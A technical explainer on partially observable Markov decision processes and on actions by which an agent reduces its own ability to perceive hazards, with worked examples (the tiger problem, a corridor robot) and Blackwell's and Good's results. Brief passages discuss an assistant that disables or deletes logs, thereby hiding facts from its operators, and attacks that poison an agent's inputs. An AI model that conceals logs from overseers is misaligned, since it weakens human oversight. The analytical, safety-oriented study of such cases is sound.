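# Actions That Reduce an Agent's Own Ability to Perceive Safety-Relevant Facts

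## How an agent's actions determine what it can know

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a robot or program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Some of its actions change how much it can find out. When a delivery robot speeds up, its camera images blur. A software agent that replaces its working notes with a short summary may lose a warning the notes contained. Such actions are perception-reducing, meaning they leave the agent with less information about a hazard than another available action would. A hazard is any feature of the situation that makes some available action harmful, whether or not the agent knows about it. For example, an undetected patch of oil on a warehouse floor is a hazard to a robot.

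Many precautions work only if the agent first notices something. For example, a robot's rule to stop when a person is in the way protects nobody if its sensors don't detect the person. This failure to perceive differs from deception, in which an agent keeps facts from its operators. Actions that reduce perception can be reasonable, because looking takes time and energy and some hazards are too rare or too mild to be worth searching for.

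Separating the sensible cases from the dangerous ones requires a model in which an action can change both the world and what the agent learns about it. Control theorists and operations researchers built such a model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in the 1960s. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) is one of the founding papers, and *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) credits the first explicit version to Drake.

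### States, actions, rewards and policies

Partially observable Markov decision processes build on a simpler model, the Markov decision process, which leaves out the problem of perception. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines this simpler model. At each step, the world is in some state s, which covers everything about the situation that matters for the task. The agent picks an action a. The world then moves to a new state s' with probability T(s' | s, a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a), a number that measures how good or bad that step was. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the world got there.

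A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 often makes later rewards count for less. This model represents harm only through the reward, so a collision is bad for the agent only to the extent that someone assigned it a negative reward.

An agent in a Markov decision process may be quite unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows which state it is in. A real robot does not always know its state, because a corridor can look like a corner and a camera can't show what is behind a closed door.

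### Observations that depend on the action

A POMDP keeps the states, actions and rewards and takes away the agent's direct view of the state. In its place the agent receives an observation o, which is whatever its sensors or tools return at that step. The link between the two is the observation function

O(o | s', a),

the probability of observing o when the agent has just taken action a and the world has ended up in state s'.

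Most of what follows depends on the a in that formula. Suppose two robots are in the same spot, facing the same obstacle, but one arrived slowly and the other at speed. The state s' may be the same for both in every respect that matters to the task, yet their chances of getting a useful reading can be quite different. In Monahan's notation, each action selects two tables of probabilities, one for how the world changes and one for how observations relate to the state, so the decision maker controls both processes.

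*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) gives two examples of sensors for a problem with two states and two possible readings. One is noisy but useful, giving the right reading 80% of the time in either state. The other always gives the first reading, so the agent learns nothing from it. One device could behave in both ways, depending on the agent's action. In the inspection problems that Spaan describes, the agent learns about the condition of a machine or a bridge only if it decides to inspect, and someone must first stop the machine or close the bridge. Smallwood and Sondik had earlier used machine maintenance as the worked example in their 1973 paper, *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*.

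It is tempting to divide actions into those that do things and those that find things out. Kaelbling and colleagues refuse the division, on the ground that in general every action has both kinds of effect. A robot that stops to ask the way arrives later. A robot that drives on may discover a dead end by crashing into it. (One can, as Spaan notes, drop the a from the observation function by writing the last action into the state. That is bookkeeping, and the dependence is still there.)

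An agent can rarely tell which state the world is in from one observation, so it needs a memory. Spaan borrows an example from Singh and colleagues in which two states look identical and the agent has two actions. In each state, one action earns a reward and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action leaves it in place and brings a penalty of the same size. The rewarded action is different in each state. An agent that reacts only to its current observation must always take the same action, so it succeeds at most once and is then penalized at every step. If it chooses at random instead, its average reward is zero. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, and after at most one failure it is rewarded at every step.

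### The belief state and its update

An agent could store its whole history of observations and actions, but that history grows without limit. It can instead keep a belief state b, which assigns to each state s the probability b(s) that the world is now in s, given that history. If the agent computes these probabilities correctly, it can choose its next action as well as it could with the full history.

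The update comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The agent held belief b, took action a and observed o. The new probability of state s' is

b'(s') = Pr(s' | b, a, o) = Pr(o | s', a, b) · Pr(s' | b, a) / Pr(o | b, a).

Once the new state and the action are fixed, the old belief tells us nothing further about the reading, so the first factor on the right is just O(o | s', a). The second factor is the chance of arriving in s' from any of the states the agent might have been in, each weighted by its old probability. Putting these in gives

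b'(s') = O(o | s', a) · Σₛ T(s' | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a).

The denominator is the total probability of the reading o, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The formula has two steps. The agent first predicts which states its action has probably led to (the sum), then corrects that prediction by weighting each possible state by how well it fits the reading. Both steps are necessary. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) acknowledge in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction, an omission that gives wrong probabilities whenever actions change the state.

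Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal and the only one the robot can recognise. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the other three. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west, and a wall at either end keeps it where it is. Based on the move alone, the probability that it is now in the goal square is one third. But the robot does not see the goal, so that probability drops to zero, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for the four squares. When it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the last square rises to 0.736. The robot learns a good deal from not seeing the goal, because its sensor would have reacted if it had been there.

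That inference is available only if the sensor would have reacted. When a reading is equally likely in every state, the factor O(o | s', a) is the same everywhere and cancels, so the agent is left with its prediction. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, call this the open-loop update, the one an agent makes when it ignores its observations:

b'(s') = Σₛ T(s' | s, a) b(s).

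If an agent doesn't look for a hazard, its belief about how likely the hazard is equals the average of the beliefs it could have reached by looking, each weighted by its probability. Looking can raise or lower the agent's estimate, depending on what it sees, but doesn't change the estimate on average.

The belief state also supplies the quantity that a rational agent maximises. Write V(b) for the highest expected total reward the agent can still collect from belief b. Then

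V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b') ],

where b' is the belief that follows from a and o. The first term is the reward the agent expects right away. The second is what it expects afterwards, averaged over the observations it might receive. There is no bonus here for knowing things. An observation raises the total only if some reading would lead the agent to choose differently later.

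The first term seems to reward the agent for merely believing that it is in a good state. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman raised this concern in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994) and answered that the agent cannot deliberately delude itself, given how it computes its beliefs. A robot that switches off its hazard sensor keeps its earlier probability that the path is clear, rather than becoming confident of it. This answer assumes, as Kaelbling and colleagues state, that the agent's model of the world and of its own sensors is correct.

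### The tiger problem

The usual test case is a small game in which an agent stands before two closed doors. One door hides a tiger and the other a reward of 10, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either. The agent can open a door or listen. Opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100, and listening carries a penalty of 1. When the agent listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time and from the other side 15%. Listening does not change where the tiger is.

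An agent that opens a door at once is as likely to be wrong as right, so its expected reward is (10 − 100)/2 = −45. If it listens first and hears a growl on the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is far better than −45 but still a loss.

A second growl on the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to about 0.97. The chance of two left growls is 0.85² = 0.7225 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15² = 0.0225 if it is on the right, so Bayes' rule gives 0.7225/0.745. Opening the right-hand door now has an expected value of about 6.7. If the second growl had come from the right, the two would have cancelled and the agent would be back at even odds. The agent's belief therefore depends on how many more growls it has heard from one side than from the other.

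| Lead of growls on one side | Probability that the tiger is there | Expected payoff of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

These figures leave out the penalty for listening. If the game ends when the agent opens a door and there is no discounting, an agent that waits for a lead of two listens about 2.7 times on average and earns about 4.0 overall. Waiting for a lead of three takes about 4.2 growls and earns 5.2. A lead of four earns only 4.2, because the extra certainty adds less reward than the extra listening takes away. Kaelbling and colleagues study a version in which the game restarts after each opening and later rewards count for less. The best policy there stops at a lead of two, since every further growl also delays later games.

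One growl falls just short of being useful. *Convex Is Back* (2025) gives the threshold for an agent with a single move left: opening a door beats listening only if the probability of a tiger behind it is below 0.1, and one growl brings it down to 0.15. In the lecture notes MIT's *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025), the plan of listening once and then opening the door opposite the growl comes out at −7.5, the −6.5 from before minus the cost of listening. Listening twice and never opening anything costs only 2. (GPT-4o, by now an old language model, nonetheless opened a door on the strength of one growl in all forty games when Chattopadhayay and Halder left it to weigh the evidence itself. When they gave it the exact probabilities, it listened 1.45 times on average before opening.)

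In the tiger problem, changing only the observation function changes what the agent should do. Kaelbling and colleagues find that when growls are correct 65% of the time, the agent should keep listening until it has heard five more growls from one side than from the other. When growls are correct half the time, listening gives the agent no information, and its belief stays at 0.5. *Convex Is Back* shows that the agent should then listen forever, at a payoff of −1 per step, because opening a door has an expected payoff of −45.

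In the repeated game, opening a door also makes the agent lose track of the tiger. The tiger moves at random to one of the two doors, and whatever the agent hears at that step is equally likely whichever door the tiger is behind. An agent that was 97% sure of the tiger's position is back at 50%. It still remembers the growls, but they only indicate where the tiger was before the move. An action can thus reduce what an agent knows through the transition probabilities T as well as through the observation probabilities O.

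### A robot in a corridor

The tiger can harm the agent only if the agent opens a door, and the agent can put that off indefinitely. But a robot delivering a parcel has to get past the dangerous spot, and how it gets there may determine what it sees. The following example reduces the robot's situation to two decisions.

A delivery robot is driving down a corridor towards a spot that has a hazard, such as a spill or a missing floor panel, with probability p. It first chooses whether to approach fast or slowly. If it goes fast, its sensor returns nothing. If it goes slowly, it incurs a penalty c for the lost time, and its sensor detects a hazard 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The observation function is as follows.

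| Approach | If there is a hazard | If there is no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | blank, always | blank, always |
| Slow | alarm 90%, clear 10% | clear, always |

When the robot arrives, it either crosses the spot or takes a detour. Crossing gives a total payoff of 10 if there is no hazard and −100 if there is one, because the robot crashes. The detour gives 4 either way. A slow approach reduces each of these payoffs by c, so a slow approach followed by a detour gives 4 − c. The robot knows all these numbers, including p, but not whether the hazard is there.

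The speed of the approach affects only c and what the robot can observe. It does not move the hazard or change the other payoffs. This is a simplification, because a real robot moving fast also brakes later and hits harder, but it separates the effect of not seeing from these other dangers.

The belief update is short. After a fast approach the robot's probability of a hazard is still p. After a slow approach and an alarm it is 1, as there are no false alarms. After a slow approach and a clear reading it is

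0.1p / (1 − 0.9p),

which for p = 0.1 is about 0.011, or roughly one chance in ninety. Crossing would settle the question too, but by then the robot has no choice left to make. What the slow approach is worth, and so how large c can be before the robot does better to drive up blind, depends on p.

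## What counts as an action that reduces the agent's perception

In the corridor, the fast approach clearly reveals less about the spill than the slow one. Most comparisons are less clear. A blurred image still shows something, and a robot that looks left sees things it would have missed by looking right. Deciding which action leaves an agent less informed requires a way to rank signals. A signal is a set of possible readings together with the probability of each reading in each state.

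### Blackwell's ordering

The standard ranking comes from the statistician David Blackwell. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, adopted a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman: signal A is at least as informative as signal B if, whatever decision is at stake, someone who sees A can do at least as well as someone who sees B. Nobody can check every possible decision, but there is an easier test. Suppose a person has only the reading from A and doesn't know the state. If that person could produce a reading from B by feeding A's reading into some random device, then B is a garbling of A. In symbols, there is a table of probabilities F such that, for every state s,

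P_B(y | s) = Σₓ F(y | x) P_A(x | s).

The device can add any amount of noise, but F has to be the same in every state, because the person running the device doesn't know which state it is.

The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example with two equally likely states and a sensor that is right three times out of four. One reading moves the probability of a state from 1/2 to 3/4 or 1/4. Two independent readings move it to 9/10 or 1/10 if they agree and leave it at 1/2 if they don't. A single reading is a garbling of the pair, since anyone who has both can discard one. The reverse is not true, because processing a single reading can't move the probability from 3/4 to 9/10 without further evidence. Similarly, in the corridor, someone with the slow robot's reading can erase it and be left with the fast robot's blank, but someone with only the blank can't recover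 an alarm from it.

Blackwell showed in 1951 that a garbling of a signal never does better than the original signal in any decision. He also proved the converse for problems with two states, but left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he proved the equivalence, including for signals with infinitely many possible readings.

Blackwell's ordering ranks one source of information above another only if the first is at least as useful for every decision, so it often leaves two sources unranked. It does not rank a smoke detector against a moisture sensor, for instance, because each detects something the other misses. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls the ordering "quite demanding" and proposes a looser one.

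### From a human's observations to the agent's own

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses this ordering to define interference with what a human sees. In its model, a human and an AI assistant share a reward, and each sees only part of the world. The assistant's action is observation-interfering if some other action has the same effects on the state and the same immediate reward, but gives the human a more informative signal whatever the human does.

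One of their examples concerns a remote machine on which logging is off by default. The assistant tries to install CUDA, software that lets programs run on graphics processors, and the installation works half the time. The assistant can install it with logging off, which produces no output, or turn logging on first, which produces a message of success or failure. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which pays 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a message the experiment has an expected payoff of −0.5, so the human should leave it alone. With a message the human runs it only when it will work, and the average payoff is 0.5. The best assistant turns logging on. (Emmons and colleagues go on to prove that even an assistant with the human's own goals must sometimes interfere.)

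Their definition concerns a human's observations, and they do not offer a version for an agent acting alone. The following is an adaptation, which puts the agent in the human's place. Let H stand for the hazard; in the corridor it has two values, spill and no spill. For an agent with belief b, an action â is strictly perception-reducing with respect to H if some other available action a meets two conditions:

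1. In every state s that the agent considers possible, T(s' | s, a) = T(s' | s, â) and R(s, a) = R(s, â), so the two actions have the same effects and earn the same reward.
2. Given b, the observation that follows a is more informative about H than the observation that follows â.

Checking the second condition requires computing Pr(o | h, b, a), the probability of each observation o for each value h of the hazard, averaged over everything else the agent is unsure of. The same calculation for â gives a second table. The condition holds if the table for â is a garbling of the table for a, and the table for a is not a garbling of the table for â.

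Including the belief b fixes a weakness that Emmons and colleagues acknowledge in their definition. Under that definition, an assistant that hides which version of Linux a machine runs may count as interfering even if the human has already seen the version and so loses nothing. They call the fix cumbersome because the assistant would have to reason about what the human has already observed. With a single agent, the relevant belief is the agent's own, so it doesn't have to reason about what someone else has observed. Another weakness remains in the single-agent case. The definition compares single actions, so it misses an action that is worse than a coin flip between two others but not worse than either of them.

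Emmons and colleagues also define the term for whole policies, but this second definition is mostly not useful for an agent acting alone. In their example, an assistant hides the incompatible versions from a list of software. A human who knows this policy can read the shortened list as advice, so hiding the other versions gives the human information. An agent that remembers everything learns nothing from its own choices, because it already has the information it based them on.

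The fast approach in the corridor fails the first condition whenever c is above zero, because it saves time. This is a trade-off case, in which the action leaves the agent less informed about H but also does useful work. Emmons and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases, reasoning that an assistant obviously has to weigh informing the human against getting things done. For an agent's own perception, that exclusion would leave out most of the interesting behaviour, including speeding up. Trade-off cases should still be judged differently from the others, because an agent gains nothing by blinding itself when an equally good action would have let it see, but may be doing the right thing if the blinding action is faster or uses fewer resources.

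In trade-off cases, H has to be something that neither action alters, or the comparison makes little sense. For example, a robot that mops the whole floor without looking no longer needs to know where the spill was. Nearly every action a robot takes is perception-reducing compared with stopping to scan the floor for an hour, and most of these actions are harmless. Even forgetting real evidence can leave an agent's average reward unchanged. In the textbook's example, an agent that earns 1 for guessing the state correctly averages 3/4 whether it has one reading or two.

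### Why the measure has to be about the hazard

Emmons and colleagues compare signals about the whole state. For an agent facing a hazard this can give the wrong answer, or none.

Suppose the corridor robot has one camera, which it can tilt up or down without penalty. Its parcel belongs behind one of four equally likely doors, and the signs above the doors show which one. There is a spill ahead with probability 0.1, independent of which door is correct. When the camera is tilted up, the robot can read the signs without error but can't see the floor. When it is tilted down, the robot can't see the signs, but it detects a spill 90% of the time if there is one and never raises a false alarm. We can measure what the robot learns in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip.

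| Camera | Bits about the door | Bits about the spill | Bits about the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Down | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Tilting the camera up raises the robot's information about the whole state from 0.39 bits to 2 bits but lowers its information about the spill from 0.39 bits to zero. A robot that tries only to reduce its overall uncertainty will therefore read the signs and drive onto the spill. The problem is worse for rare hazards because they involve little uncertainty, however much damage they would do. A hazard with a probability of 0.1 involves only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and one with a probability of 0.001 involves about 0.01 bits.

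Blackwell's ordering does not rank the two camera views over the whole state, since neither is a garbling of the other. When only the spill is considered, however, the upward view is a garbling of the downward one, so the ordering ranks the downward view higher. Because the two positions require the same resources, tilting the camera up is strictly perception-reducing with respect to the spill.

*Comparing experiments* (Pruss, 2025) draws the same distinction in philosophy of science. A geology department needs to know whether any of its members weighs 150 kilograms or more, because its caving harnesses are rated only for people below that weight. Weighing every member to the nearest hundred kilograms answers the question, while weighing a thousand random people around the world to the nearest kilogram yields far more data but doesn't answer it. An experiment that reveals everything another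 does is at least as good for any question. When neither reveals everything the other does, one can still be better for a particular question.

In *Variational Goal-Oriented Optimal Experimental Design for Mixed-Distribution Quantities of Interest*, Cheng, Huan and Pan (2026) choose which waves to use when testing how a ship rolls. They want to know the share of time the ship would spend tilted past a safe angle. Quite different combinations of damping and wave forces can lead to the same share, so a test that tells those combinations apart may reveal little about the danger. A signal can never hold more information about the danger than about all the ship's parameters together, but the test that reveals the most about the parameters may not necessarily reveal the most about the danger.

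Even when both signals bear on the decision, the one that carries more bits can be less useful. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem with three states. In one state, which has probability 3/8, every action earns 0. In each of the other two, a different action earns 1. One signal carries about 0.66 bits about the state and leads to an average payoff of 3/8. Another carries about 0.31 bits and leads to an average payoff of 1/2. The first signal's extra bits mostly help identify the state in which the agent's choice makes no difference.

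Their example also helps in choosing H. Merging the state where no action has a positive payoff with a particular one of the other two makes the two signals equally informative about the merged variable, though one still leads to a higher payoff. H must therefore distinguish any two situations if some action would do more harm in one than in the other. For example, "spill or no spill" is too coarse if oil is dangerous and water is not.

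### Three ways to lose a warning

A warning has to be present in the world, reach the agent's sensors and stay in its memory. An action can prevent any of these, and the model represents each case differently.

An action can prevent a signal from reaching the agent, as when a robot speeds up and its sensor returns a blank. In the model, the action has selected a worse observation function O. Later reasoning can't recover the missing signal. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tests a shield, a component that blocks actions it can't show to be safe. In a runway-alignment task, one noisy reading may fit several positions that call for different steering. The shield can prevent an overconfident correction, but "it cannot recover information that the sensor channel never supplied".

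The signal may instead arrive but be missing from the agent's memory when it matters. A standard POMDP cannot represent this, because its belief state summarizes everything the agent has observed. The model needs a limited memory whose contents the agent's actions can change. Forgetting is then a garbling. For example, an agent that is 90% sure after two matching readings goes back to 75% if it forgets one of them. Language-model agents can lose warnings this way during compaction, when a shorter summary replaces their earlier history. The policy-level definition becomes useful for a forgetful agent, because if the agent reliably copies every warning into its summary, a summary without warnings is evidence that there were none.

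An action can also destroy evidence in the world. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) simulate a kitchen where a person can't see that the floor is wet but can see a warning sign. A robot trained only on its own cooking task drives over the sign and knocks it down, and the person slips. A robot whose reward also accounts for how the person fares afterwards drives around the sign, losing 2 points to spare the person the 10-point loss from slipping. Only the person loses information in these simulations, because the robot sees everything. If the robot also relied on the sign to know that the floor was wet, knocking it down would deprive the robot of that information too.

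The strict definition excludes every action that destroys evidence. The sign is part of the state, so driving over it and driving around it never have "the same effects". Loosening the first condition would fix this. The two actions could leave different evidence, as long as both leave the hazard as it was and any later sequence of actions earns the same rewards after either of them.

Sometimes the agent still has its evidence, but the evidence no longer applies. Klassen and colleagues mention a robot that clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder and no longer knows exactly where they are. If it threw a knife, it has lost track of a hazard, just as the agent in the tiger problem does when the tiger moves and the growls it heard earlier become useless.

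How much these losses matter depends on how long they last. A loss is temporary if the agent can recover the information before it has to choose an action that the hazard could make harmful, and permanent otherwise. If the robot blurs its camera by speeding up in a long corridor, the loss is temporary because the robot can slow down before it reaches the spill. In a short corridor, the same burst of speed causes a permanent loss. Memory can also make up for poor observations. In one of the shielding tests, the agent has only three possible observations for 50 states, and each observation covers states that require incompatible actions. The sequence of past actions and observations rules out many states that the current observation does not.

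The moment of decision is also the right time to compare what two actions have revealed. Suppose a robot skips a calibration step that would have measured the bias in its floor sensor. The bias is unrelated to the spill, so the robot loses no information about the spill at that moment, but its next floor reading will be harder to interpret. The textbook includes an exercise, based on work by Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, on a stricter ordering in which one signal must remain better than another whatever further signal the agent combines them with. Few pairs of signals will pass that test, so it is more practical to compare the information the agent will have, from all sources, when it reaches the spill.

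### Trying the definition on four cases

An action can be classified as perception-reducing only with respect to a particular hazard. For example, a driver might hear a noise from the back seat and turn to look. Pruss (2025), in *More on experiments*, counts deliberately turning one's head at a noise as an experiment, because one does it to find out what is there. Turning helps the driver find out whether a child is choking in the back, but it reduces the driver's ability to see a cyclist ahead.

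Switching off a noisy alarm can reduce an agent's perception even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose the probability of a hazard is 0.1, and the alarm sounds for 90% of hazards but also 30% of the time when there is none. The probability of a hazard rises to only 0.25 if the alarm sounds and falls to 0.016 if it stays silent. *Comparing binary experiments for non-binary questions* (Pruss, 2025) gives a shortcut for comparing two-outcome signals on a yes-or-no question. One signal is at least as good as another if the range between the two probabilities it can lead to contains the other's range. With the alarm off, the probability stays at 0.1, which lies inside the range from 0.016 to 0.25, so the agent is less informed without the alarm.

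The agent could instead replace the alarm with a quieter model that catches half of all hazards and gives a false alarm 1% of the time, which has a range from 0.053 to 0.85. Neither alarm's range contains the other's, so the definition doesn't settle whether the replacement reduces the agent's perception. The noisy alarm is better for ruling out a hazard, and the quiet one is better for confirming it. This assumes the agent can listen to an alarm without missing anything else. If its attention is limited, constant false alarms may crowd out other warnings, and it might know more with the alarm off.

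Whether deleting a log reduces the agent's perception depends on what the agent remembers from it. If the agent has read the log and still has everything relevant in memory, it loses nothing. If it never read the log, or has since forgotten it, it loses the evidence permanently unless there is a copy. Turning logging off beforehand has much the same result, except that the evidence is never recorded.

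Choosing not to open a report counts even though it is an omission, because the definition compares what the agent does with whatever else it could have done. If the agent would give up nothing by opening the report, leaving it closed is strictly perception-reducing. Usually opening it takes time, so leaving it closed is a trade-off. The loss is temporary as long as the agent can still go back and read the report.

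Whether leaving the report unopened reduces the agent's perception can also depend on whose probabilities one uses. Suppose the report contains a warning, but the agent is certain that it holds only old invoices. Opening it would reveal nothing under the agent's own belief b, so leaving it closed reduces nothing. But leaving it closed does reduce the agent's perception under the probabilities of an engineer who knows what such reports contain. The agent's probabilities are the right ones for judging whether it acted rationally, while judging whether it acted safely requires the engineer's.

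### Problems that look similar

An agent can lack information because of how someone built it. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) studies where a designer should put a limited number of sensors. In a grid of nine squares, two well-placed sensors let an agent that starts in a random square reach the goal in 2.25 steps on average, as quickly as if it could see everything. With two badly placed sensors, it needs at least 2.75. The designer chooses where the sensors go, and what the agent observes depends only on which square it is in, so it can reduce its own perception only by moving to a square where it observes less.

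Sensors can also fail without the agent choosing it. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) considers cameras that drift out of calibration and damaged temperature sensors, and examines how far the real observation function can depart from the assumed one before a policy's performance falls below a set level. Here the agent's model of its sensors is wrong. A robot that turns off its camera at least keeps its earlier estimate of the danger, but one with a broken camera may treat a frozen image of a clear floor as new evidence and become more confident with every frame that the floor is clear. Sensor failure and perception-reducing actions overlap when the agent causes the damage, for example by driving through dust that coats the lens.

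In an attack, someone else chooses what the agent sees. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security for AI agents, describes attacks as untrusted or poisoned inputs that corrupt the link between the state and the observation. Klassen and colleagues distinguish ignorance from false belief, which helps separate attacks from perception-reducing actions. An attacker can make an agent confident of something untrue, whereas a perception-reducing action only leaves the agent unsure if it has a correct model of its sensors. Emmons and colleagues similarly prefer "interference" to "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy becomes less certain but still assigns the right probabilities.

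Concealment from an overseer is the easiest of these to confuse with self-blinding, since one action can do both. For example, an agent that deletes a log without reading it keeps the contents from both itself and its operators. If it reads and remembers the log before deleting it, it hides the contents only from its operators. If it leaves the log in place but never opens it, it reduces only its own perception.

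## Why more information should never hurt, and when it does

A rational agent acting alone never does better on average by turning down free information, such as by leaving a log closed when opening it would take no time or effort. Philosophers call this result Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a paper on it in 1967. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why someone betting on a horse should use the probability based on everything they know about the race, rather than one based on part of it. As Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Frank Ramsey had already sketched a proof in an unpublished note, and the logician Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931. Blackwell's work on comparing signals contains the theorem as a special case, and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) used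 the same comparison to put a price on information.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an agent with belief b must choose one action. Write U(s, a) for the total payoff of action a in state s. Without looking, the best the agent can expect is

V(b) = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) U(s, a).

Now let the agent see an observation o before it chooses. Each o arrives with some probability Pr(o) and changes the belief to bₒ, after which the agent can expect V(bₒ). The value of information is the average payoff with the observation minus the payoff without it. According to the theorem, this difference is never negative:

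Σₒ Pr(o) V(bₒ) − V(b) ≥ 0.

The proof depends on V being convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For any single action, the expected payoff is a weighted average of its payoffs in the different states, so it is linear in the belief. In the corridor, crossing has an expected payoff of 10 − 110p, and the detour gives 4 whatever p is. Plotted against p, these are a falling line and a flat one, and V is the higher of the two at each p. It falls steeply until the lines cross at p ≈ 0.055 and is level from there on. V is convex because the maximum of several straight lines is always convex.

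Looking also leaves the agent's estimate unchanged on average. At p = 0.1, the slow robot's estimate goes to 1 with probability 0.09 and to about 0.011 with probability 0.91. Its average payoff after looking is therefore the height, at 0.1, of the straight line joining the curve's points at 0.011 and 1. Since V is convex, that line can't be below the curve there. The same argument, known as Jensen's inequality, works for any number of states and readings. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that every decision problem corresponds to a convex function of the agent's belief and every such function corresponds to a decision problem, so convexity is the only restriction on V.

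Good's own proof doesn't use graphs. An agent that can't see the reading has to pick one action for all readings, while an agent that sees it can pick the best action for each. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that suits it best. The second policy can't do worse, because the government could still give every state the same regime. Looking is strictly better than not looking if there is some chance that the reading would show another action to be better than the one the agent would have picked without it.

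The same reasoning gives Blackwell's result that a garbling of a signal never does better than the original. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* compares a weather forecast that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 80% of the time. Taking an umbrella with probability 7/8 when the better forecast is for rain, and with probability 1/8 when it isn't, has the same results as always following the worse forecast. The better forecast also allows plans that the worse one doesn't, so its best plan is at least as good. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version of this result for an agent that retrieves parts of its own history, showing that retrieving more never lowers the expected value of its best next action.

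### What looking is worth in the corridor

A robot that looks and follows its sensor earns 10 if there is no hazard, 4 if it detects one and −100 if it misses one. Before the cost of going slowly, its expected payoff is

10(1 − p) + 4(0.9p) − 100(0.1p) = 10 − 16.4p.

At p = 0.1, the expected payoff from looking is 8.36. A robot that doesn't look should take the detour, for a payoff of 4, so looking adds 4.36. At p = 0.01, a robot that doesn't look should cross, for an expected payoff of 8.9. Looking raises this to 9.84, a gain of about 0.94.

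| Probability of a hazard | Best payoff without looking | Best payoff with looking | Value of looking | Chance of a crash without looking | Chance of a crash with looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.90 | 9.84 | 0.94 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.055 | 4.00 | 9.10 | 5.10 | 0 | 0.55% |
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 8.36 | 4.36 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 4.00 | 6.72 | 2.72 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking is most valuable when p is near 0.055, where the robot is almost indifferent between crossing and taking the detour. When p is above about 0.37, looking has no value because the robot would take the detour even after a clear reading.

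The last two columns show that information can raise the robot's payoff and also make it crash more often. At p = 0.1, a robot that doesn't look always takes the detour and never crashes. A robot that looks will cross if its sensor detects no hazard, and in one run out of a hundred it drives onto a hazard that the sensor missed. The shorter route is worth that risk under the robot's reward function, but whether the function is right depends on how fairly −100 measures the harm.

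Information can therefore leave an agent worse off in a particular case. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives an example in which the information is true. Someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7. They plan to stay in, then learn that it isn't raining, which raises the average for going out to 10. They go out, but it is windy, so they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by staying in. The theorem guarantees only that information helps more than it hurts on average.

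### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs five assumptions. Looking must change nothing except what the agent believes. Nobody else may react to what the agent knows. The agent's later self must use the information as the agent now wants. The agent's beliefs must be exact probabilities, which it updates correctly. It must prefer whatever has the highest expected payoff.

If an agent prefers not to look when looking would reveal more and take nothing away, at least one of these assumptions must be false. But the comparison has to cover everything that matters to the decision. A robot that tilts its camera up to read door signs may be acting rationally even if all five assumptions hold, because it trades one kind of information for another.

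### When others react

In games with competing interests, information can hurt everyone. Suppose two players guess the colour of a hidden card, which is equally likely to be red or black, and the second player hears the first one's guess. A correct guess earns 6 if the other player is wrong and 2 if both are right, and a wrong guess earns nothing. If neither has seen the card, the second player does best to guess the opposite colour, and each earns 3 on average. If the first player has seen the card and the second knows it, the first guesses correctly, the second copies, and both earn 2. The first player is worse off only because the second knows that the first has seen the card. If the first player had looked in secret, the second would still have guessed the opposite colour and the first would have earned 6.

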